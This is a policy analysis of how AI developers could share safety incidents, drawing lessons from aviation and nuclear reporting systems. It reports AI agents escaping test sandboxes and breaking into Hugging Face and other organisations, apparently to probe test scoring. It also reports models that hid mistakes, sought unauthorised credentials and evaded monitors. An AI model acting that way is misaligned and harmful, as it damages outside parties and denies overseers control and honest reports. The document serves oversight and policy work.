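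In the last case the airline has become safer, but someone who looked only at the reports would think it had become 50 percent more dangerous. If managers then tell crews to lower the number of reports, pilots can easily do so by reporting less.

The airline can often tell which explanation is right by checking its flight recordings. If the recordings show as many errors per flight as before, the pilots have become more candid. This works only for events the equipment can detect. A recording won't show that a crew misunderstood a clearance but happened to fly the right path.

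French nuclear plants provide some evidence of the problem. Bizet (2017) studied their reports of significant safety events and found that local monitoring made plants comply better with reporting guidelines but did not change how much care they took over safety. A closely monitored plant could therefore report more events and look more dangerous than a similar unmonitored plant.

Hausman avoided much of this difficulty by choosing measures that are hard for operators to manipulate. A plant can't hide a sudden loss of power because meters record the electricity it sends to the grid. The NRC's count of significant events is less reliable in this respect, since someone has to notice a problem before it can be counted. The corrosion at Davis-Besse, for example, grew without adding to the count until workers found it in 2002.

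Even if a study found that the airlines with the most reports had the fewest accidents, the reports might not be the cause. Well-run airlines might be better both at earning their pilots' trust, which encourages reporting, and at maintaining their aircraft, which prevents accidents.

### How much credit sharing can claim

Nearly everyone joined these systems, which is good for safety but makes their effect hard to measure. Every utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no nonmembers to compare with members. Even if some had stayed out, they could have benefited when manufacturers and regulators acted on what members had learned.

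Sharing seems likely to have added more than a little to the improvements that regulation, better technology and the owners' own financial interests would have brought anyway. The industry-wide figures can't rule out a smaller effect, but some cases can be traced from beginning to end. The best example is the fall in reports of false terrain warnings after CAST adopted fixes based on ASIAS data. Pilots could have stopped reporting the warnings, but the fall followed a specific change aimed at a known cause.

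The evidence best supports sharing as a way for companies to find and remove hazards that none of them could easily have understood alone, as they did here. Claims about how many lives sharing has saved have much weaker support, and nobody has shown that fewer false warnings prevented a crash.

ASIAS could provide a better test. Airlines joined it in different years, so MITRE could compare how often each airline had unstable approaches or terrain warnings before and after it joined. MITRE would need recordings from before each airline joined and would have to account for safety advice that reached non-members. Outsiders can't do this study because the airlines' recordings are confidential.

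## What AI developers share about safety today

AI developers have nothing like ASIAS, which holds data from nearly every US airline, or INPO, which inspects every American nuclear plant. Six large companies share some safety information under a confidential agreement. Another group of companies has proposed a reporting exchange, and three of the six are planning a standards body. Several governments also require reports of serious incidents. These arrangements were first seriously tested in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.

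### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
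- Threats from people who want to manipulate a model or get access to it without permission.
- Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Before the agreement, the Forum had shared a little safety information. It alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. The agreement extended this sharing to unpublished material.

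Only members receive the information. The Forum says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. A company may use what it receives only for safety and security, such as to test its own models or improve its defences. Offshore drillers feared that sharing would give away their technology, and this rule partly addresses that fear.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to write guidance and build test sets for biology or cybersecurity requests that could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose.

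It is hard to tell how much this has achieved. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members but gives no example of a flaw that one company found and another then fixed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the details of the agreement's use unclear in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and the Forum's later updates have clarified little. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, since attackers could use them, but it could publish the number of warnings and the number of fixes that followed without helping attackers. Each company apparently decides for itself what to do with a warning, and the Forum does not describe any follow-up like INPO's inspections.

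The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the continuous, voluntary exchange of lessons from the formal notice that a company sends a government after a serious event. The Forum argues that near misses usually belong in the voluntary exchange, because officials would struggle to find the important events if companies had to report every odd one. It also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties.

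Aviation supports part of this argument. NASA receives candid reports largely because the FAA agreed not to use them against the people who file them. But the Forum's members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. Omissions are also hard to spot in a purely voluntary system. INPO can check its members' reports against mandatory ones, but the Forum told a government workshop that month that it has no part in mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, takes the opposite position on near misses, arguing that developers should be required to report them.

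The agreement also seems better suited to reporting that people are attacking or misusing a model than to reporting that a model has misbehaved on its own. A company could presumably report this misbehavior as a dangerous capability, because the Forum gives "model autonomy" as an example. But none of the three categories is specifically for incidents, and the industry had a serious incident two months after the paper appeared.

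### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models, acting as agents, were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for publishing and downloading AI models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the agents accessed limited private data and that OpenAI considers this its most severe event of the kind so far.

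Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the incident to July 9. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) puts the attack on Hugging Face at July 11 to 13. Knowledge of it then spread in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Someone had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it |
| July 20 | The attackers were probably OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI made the connection |
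| July 21 | OpenAI's models had escaped from a test | OpenAI announced it |
| End of July | Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations | Anthropic reviewed its old tests and announced the results |
| August 26 | How the agents had behaved, in detail | OpenAI and an outside evaluator, METR, published reports |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible, and by then the victim had already disclosed the attack publicly.

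Anthropic's response to the OpenAI incident is the clearest case of one developer learning from another. According to Hardwareluxx, the incident apparently prompted Anthropic to check more than 140,000 of its own test runs, and the company found three in which its models had got into other organisations' live systems. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) explains that a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic seems to have learned of the OpenAI incident from a public announcement. The Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* lists no updates after May 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the Forum also circulated a warning.

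Anthropic's tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The technical causes differed, because OpenAI's agents found their own way out of their test environment and Anthropic's did not have to. But in both cases, agents that were meant to attack practice targets attacked real ones once they could reach them. If OpenAI had known this in the spring, it might have checked its test environment more carefully.

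Before both the TWA 514 crash and the Three Mile Island accident, someone at another company knew about a similar earlier incident and failed to pass the information on. At Anthropic, apparently nobody knew about the problem, so a sharing agreement could not have helped until someone looked through the records.

Developers could also have drawn the wrong lesson from the first public account. In early August, SiliconANGLE reported that the models had broken in to get test answers. Later that month, METR concluded from its investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. A developer who relied on the first account might have focused on hiding the answers, which would not necessarily have removed the agents' motive for breaking in. GovAI credits the voluntary investigations with finding concrete lessons but says their limited scope left important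 questions open.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly identified incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

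### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Hugging Face then helped write a proposal for reporting such incidents more systematically. On July 27, six days after OpenAI's announcement, technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. A week later it had more than 120 members and had proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft for comment.

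Under the proposed SAFE initiative, organisations would send the alliance confidential reports of security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse them, notify anyone affected, look for safeguards that kept failing across its membership and recommend fixes. Muncaster (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules for others to reuse. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single vendor could control the findings.

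The software industry already has a system for publishing security flaws, but it is designed for flaws that can be fixed. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an agent uses access it should never have had, there is "no patch to issue". He thinks near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news.

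Like NASA's ASRS, SAFE would keep reports confidential and cover near misses, but it could not offer legal protection. The draft leaves companies' existing legal, contractual and regulatory duties in place, and a private group has no power to change them. A company could therefore report an event honestly and still be sued over it. SAFE would also find it harder than NASA to conceal who had reported, because very few companies train the most capable models. If an organisation learned from SAFE that someone's agent had broken into its systems, it might easily guess whose agent it was.

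When the alliance published the draft in August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Their models had carried out the best-known breaches, so SAFE would miss many of the most useful reports if these companies stayed out. Two other members of the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon and Microsoft, were contributing software to the alliance and could in principle connect it with the Forum.

### A standards body that has not opened

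In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI. On September 15 OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The body had not launched by late September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. They were still looking for a leader and had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which is easy to confuse with SAFE.

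SAFA's proposed work is closer to INPO's inspections than to an exchange of incident reports. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes a body that would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release. The companies were also considering whether the body should test models itself. The published plans do not mention collecting reports of near misses or passing lessons between developers, although a body that tested several companies' models would be well placed to notice problems they shared.

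Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the proposed authority (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, and that the labs first wanted federal oversight. The Information reported that they now intended to proceed without it. That would make SAFA weaker than FINRA, which answers to a federal regulator. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom is also discouraging, since the plant's owner changed course only after the NRC shut the plant down.

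Meta belongs to the Forum but not to this group. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products.

### Duties to tell governments

The table compares the main government rules on when a developer must report an incident and shows how each applied to Hugging Face.

| Rule or demand | Deadline | The Hugging Face breach |
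|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | OpenAI notified the EU, but it is unclear whether it had to |
| White House task force | Immediately | The demand came three months later |

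California's law covers "critical safety incidents", which Fischer and Presta consider a narrow category. The New York and Illinois laws shorten the reporting deadline but use essentially the same definition. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet this definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no known breakout clearly has.

The EU's rules are broader, but their exact scope is uncertain. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

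The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on August 2, 2026, after the breach. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of that report, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and wanted to know more about their security, use of outside evaluators and model monitoring. The Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

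Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not cover testing but says they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even on the official's reading, a developer would not have to report an agent that tried to escape and failed.

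GovAI also points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. An AI developer can therefore report an incident to the EU without other developers learning from it, whereas a nuclear plant's mandatory reports to the NRC are public.

The US federal government made its own demand after an incident that affected it directly. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic told the government about them itself.

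The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

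The demand carries political weight but little legal force. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House safety accord in September, but it sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators. On December 3 officials met the signatories and agreed on dates for implementing it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place a month later.

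Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on October 16 that fits cases like Hugging Face much better than the state laws do. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out its main definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that get around its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable risk of it. The agencies do not treat a hacker tricking the agent into acting as the primary cause of a control incident.

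The guidance also gives companies a way to report both kinds of event to the agencies. But Hoefer warns that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. As Hoefer describes it, the task force's demand included no waiver like the one the FAA gives pilots.

### What the companies have not published

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies' own announcements. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more cases, including models that hid their mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to the public internet. The earliest dated from the previous October. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework for such disclosures.

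OpenAI announced its own rules the same day. Any employee can flag a case, and an employee who is overruled on disclosure can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will understandably take longer, so disclosure will often be slowest when a model has harmed someone outside the company.

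After one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

The security company Manifold Security has tried to measure how quickly companies disclose harmful actions by AI agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that in 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026, the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent identified the exact model and version. Without a root cause, another company has trouble telling whether its own agents could do the same thing. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, and its list includes cases from companies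 that aren't frontier developers.

Some of the delay in reporting incidents occurs because developers don't notice them right away. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that began at discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and the report. Pilots often know when they have made a mistake, but an AI developer may have to search its logs to find out what its agents did, much as airlines search their flight recordings.

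In September, Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got around monitors and safeguards. Most of the results were not public, and sources knew of no tangible harm from the incidents.

The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. The companies set up tests to provoke this behaviour, so harder testing would produce more incidents even if the models stayed the same. Sorting incidents by severity could also hide a pattern among the milder ones, as it did near Reagan National. A behaviour that looks like an oddity in one company's records might look more serious if several others had seen it too. The Frontier Model Forum could compare its members' records, but its published updates do not mention doing so.

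## Which conditions of the norm hold for AI developers

Airlines and nuclear operators had several advantages that made sharing safety information easier, and AI developers have only some of them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he cited the airlines as a precedent.

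| Condition | How aviation or nuclear power met it | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Three Mile Island stopped the whole nuclear industry from expanding | Partly |
| Liability or insurance that spreads one firm's loss | Reactor owners must help pay for one another's accidents | No |
| Lessons separable from trade secrets | An airline can report a confusing approach without revealing its business plans | For some lessons |
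| Common designs | Airlines fly the same aircraft types, and reactors use a few designs | For hazards more than for fixes |
| Agreed definitions of an incident | Federal rules list what nuclear plants must report | Not yet |
| Trusted third party | NASA, MITRE and INPO hold the reports | Not yet |
| A regulator behind the voluntary scheme | The NRC can close a reactor | In some states and the EU |
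| Time to learn between generations | Aircraft and reactors run for decades | Only for lessons that outlast a model |
| Known, small membership | Nearly every airline and every nuclear operator belongs | Only among the leading US companies |

### Shared fate

One AI developer's accident already causes trouble for the others. The White House demanded immediate disclosure from every developer after an incident at Anthropic alone. Politicians may well go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their midterm vote.

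So far, however, an accident has mostly hurt the company that had it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, but no regulator stopped its rivals. A customer who stops trusting one company's model can switch to another's, much as an airline can switch from Boeing to Airbus.

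Competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that if a company spends more on safety, it releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to fund its next model.

Anthropic openly rejects part of the norm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Competing on safety gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safeguards, which is valuable in an industry with few rules. But a company that sells itself as the safe choice has more to lose by admitting a near miss. Developers could perhaps compete on their safeguards while agreeing not to exploit one another's incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is a start, since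 it lets members use the information they receive only for safety and security. However, a company can still advertise against a rival that has disclosed an incident publicly.

AI executives at least say they believe a serious accident is possible, which Boeing's managers apparently did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that "accidents are going to happen" (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). It is harder to tell how much this belief affects what they do. Karpf points out that Amodei's worries have not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

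### Liability and insurance

The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, but no law does this for AI developers. Ordinary lawsuits target the company that caused the harm, so its rivals pay nothing. Thomas argues that even the company at fault will discount the worst risks, because a catastrophe would bankrupt it long before it had paid for the damage.

Thomas also doubts that insurance could do a regulator's job. He notes that private nuclear insurance covers only $500 million. For large reactors, the other owners provide the next layer of coverage, so each has a financial stake in how the rest run their plants. Thomas mistakenly writes that the government provides that layer.

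If Congress made AI developers share losses in the same way and one company's model did $2 billion of damage, the company's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The Forum's six members would split the remaining $1.5 billion, paying $250 million each, whereas the same amount split across the nuclear industry would be about $16 million per reactor. AI companies facing a $250 million bill would want to hear about one another's near misses. But careful developers would subsidise careless ones, and a company might take more risks if it knew that others would help pay.

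Thomas describes a proposal called "private governance" that would give companies a stake in one another's conduct without making them share a bill. Developers that joined a government-certified body would get protection from some lawsuits. If one member's failure led the government to withdraw the body's certification, every member would lose that protection. Members would therefore have a strong reason to press one another to behave, as INPO's chief executives do. They could also be tempted to hide one another's failures, so the government would need its own way of finding out about them.

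### Safety lessons and trade secrets

Developers can share some safety lessons while giving competitors little advantage. A developer can tell rivals that a test environment had an open internet connection without revealing how it trained the model. It can also describe how criminals tried to misuse its product, or which monitoring tool failed to detect an agent looking for passwords.

Lessons about why a model misbehaved are harder to share, because the cause may lie in how the company trained it. Thomas lists training data and reinforcement learning techniques among the details that companies keep secret but outsiders need to judge risk. (In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) If a reward taught a model to get around its limits, rivals would need to know about that reward to avoid the same mistake, but the information might also help them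 build a better model. Boeing had a similar difficulty with the 737 MAX, because a full account of the hazard would have affected sales.

Secrecy also matters more in AI for reasons unrelated to competition. A stolen collection of working jailbreaks could help someone make a weapon, whereas a file of unstable aircraft approaches would be of little use to an enemy. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details of dangerous capabilities. An exchange of incident reports could similarly share the cause of an event more widely than the method of attack.

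### Common designs

Airlines can learn from each other's near misses because they fly the same aircraft. AI developers build their own models, but the models seem to fail in similar ways. Over a few months, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of the agents in OpenAI's breach ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

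A warning about one company's agents is therefore likely to be useful to another company, particularly if it concerns the test environment or the agents' permissions. A fix may not transfer as well. Airlines could install the same terrain warning system in thousands of aircraft, but a training change that removes a behavior from one model may have no effect on another.

Pooling statistics is also hard. Nuclear operators can combine the failure records of a valve because the valves are alike and operators test them in similar ways. If one developer's agents try to escape in 2 of every 1,000 test runs and another's in 10, the second company may have run harder tests. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They suggest the companies pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that results from different evaluators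 are comparable. Without comparable results, developers can swap accounts of individual events, as INPO's members do, but can't produce benchmarks like those of ASIAS.

### What counts as an incident

The Frontier Model Forum looks to aviation and nuclear power for lessons and acknowledges that its own field is still in the early stages of developing ways to share information. California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The federal guidance of October 2026 would cover both the breach and near misses, but companies do not have to follow it.

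Zaheed Kara, who wrote GovAI's September policy brief, makes seven recommendations to close these gaps:

- Require developers to report near misses.
- Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
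- Try out "safe harbors", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these have a precedent in aviation or nuclear power. The NTSB investigates accidents independently, the FAA's waiver is a kind of safe harbor, and INPO checks that plants have made their fixes. Identifying the agent is a newer problem. Airliners have registration numbers, but when Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

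Kara's recommendations depart furthest from aviation on near misses, most of which aviation learns about through voluntary reports. A broad duty to report near misses could also overwhelm the people reading the reports, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands of cases. The nuclear system suggests a compromise in which the law requires reports of a limited class of near misses, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, and leaves milder events to a voluntary exchange. The mandatory reports would help reveal whether companies were leaving things out of the voluntary ones.

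A safe harbor for AI developers would be harder to create than the FAA's waiver. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because it would impose the fine itself. An AI developer may have to answer to California, New York, the European Commission and private plaintiffs, and a promise from one would not bind the others.

### A trusted third party

Several organisations could hold AI developers' reports, but none has the trust and access that MITRE has in aviation. The Forum already passes information between its members, but it also argues for limits on what they must report to governments. The same kind of conflict led the oil spill commission to want a safety institute independent of the industry's lobbyists.

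Amodei has proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, with employee-like access to its systems and training. He has suggested METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Altman has agreed to admit evaluators too. If the same organisation worked inside both companies, it could notice a problem they shared, as INPO's visiting inspectors can, but its contracts would have to let it say so. Nguyen and colleagues write that evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and for one release at a time.

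It also matters who pays the evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. INPO shows that an inspector can be tough on the companies that fund it, but its funding comes from all the nuclear operators. An evaluator that depends on one developer for a large contract has more to fear from displeasing that developer.

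### A regulator behind the scheme

Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the regulators who oversee banks. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties. Peach Bottom supports his argument, since the company did not change in response to INPO's warnings until the NRC had closed the plant.

No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). The government does have other powers over developers, such as the export controls it imposed on two Anthropic models and lifted around the end of June, according to *July 2026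 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But using such powers in occasional disputes is a poor substitute for regular oversight.

States and the European Union have gone further. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Office can now demand information. These rules give developers some reason to find and fix problems before an official asks about them.

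David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, opposes creating a federal regulator. He argues that "a DMV for AI" would leave models queuing for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). This is a reasonable worry about mandatory approval before release. It applies much less to an agency that receives incident reports and can order a company to correct a known fault, because new models would not have to wait for the agency's approval.

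Congress is considering several possible regulators. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is revising it to expand incident reporting and let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Lau and colleagues.

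Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable risk of the model soon causing a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in losses (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The NRC had to meet a much lower standard to close the Peach Bottom plant, which it did because operators were asleep.

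Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may help these bills, but Trump has strongly opposed AI guardrails.

### Time to learn

Airlines and nuclear operators could spend years on a fix because the equipment stayed in use. CAST adopted its first fixes from ASIAS data a year after ASIAS finished the study. The NRC took 11 years to close its bulletin on the fault at Byron, and most of the reactors were still in use by then.

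AI developers replace their models much faster than airlines replace aircraft or utilities replace reactors, so a lesson about one model's behaviour may be out of date before a committee agrees on a response. Amodei writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. Holland & Knight summarise his concern that companies now use AI to build its successors, which shortens the time between generations.

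Airlines needed years to fit their aircraft with terrain warnings, but an AI developer can change its agents' permissions or disconnect a test environment much faster. Lessons about permissions and test environments also stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model, since an accidental internet connection is dangerous whichever model is using it. Developers would probably learn most by concentrating on such lessons and circulating them within days, as INPO does with urgent messages. Rapid sharing is less promising for faults inside the models, which are harder to diagnose and fix.

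Amodei's proposal to slow development would give safety researchers more time. Sharing incident reports does not depend on a slowdown, but reports about older models become less useful the faster models change.

### Who would have to take part

There are few leading American developers. Thomas writes that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Forum, and expects that an AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen members. Executives in a group that small can know one another and notice who is not contributing. But each member also has a lot of power, and reports are hard to keep anonymous in a small group.

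Some important developers are outside this group. An open-weight developer publishes the trained parameters of its model, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own computers. The developer has no logs of what those copies do and cannot switch them off. If a copy breaks into a hospital's network, the person running it may be the only one who knows, and may have intended it.

Open-weight developers could still report what they see in their own tests and use other companies' lessons before publishing a model. The proposed SAFE exchange is better placed to reach them than the Forum because its drafters include Hugging Face and Red Hat, which work with open software. Once a dangerous model has been published, though, users who receive a warning can ignore it.

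Foreign developers, particularly Chinese ones, are an even harder case. The American companies want to share information partly to protect themselves from Chinese competitors that copy their models. China is suspicious too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

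Soviet and Western nuclear operators overcame a similar division when they joined WANO after Chernobyl. But they did not compete for customers, and it took a disaster to bring them together. AI developers could begin by sharing only warnings about agents escaping from tests, which would reveal little about how to build a better model. American and Chinese rivals would still have to decide whether they could trust each other with details of their weaknesses.

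### Which institution to copy

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of these industries. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and uses them to make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Forum and two to national regulators. It argues that voluntary schemes can use companies' expertise and resources well without overburdening them.

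The point about expertise holds up well. CAST relied on specialists from Boeing, Airbus and the airlines, and INPO borrows many of its inspectors from its members. In AI, too, the people who understand the models best work for the companies. But the voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power worked alongside strong regulators, so their success doesn't show that the Forum could achieve as much by itself. Simpson and colleagues address regulators as well as industry, which is consistent with this. Their paper came out in January 2025, before the Forum's members had agreed to share unpublished information and well before the breaches of 2026.

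In September 2026, Altman named the FAA, a regulator, and the NTSB, an accident investigator, as models. He did not include an industry body for sharing safety information, such as ASIAS, CAST or INPO. Most of what he described, investigating each accident and learning from it, is the NTSB's job. An AI version of the NTSB would have been valuable after the Hugging Face breach, when outsiders depended on investigations that OpenAI had chosen to allow. But it would not routinely receive reports of tests that nearly went wrong.

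Others want to copy FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version in July in which developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

Thomas has a more detailed plan, in which Congress would create a federal agency, require the largest developers to join the Forum, and give the Forum power to write binding rules. Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors. If a new model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to run further safety tests before release. If it released the model without running them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If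 the Forum did nothing, the federal agency could step in.

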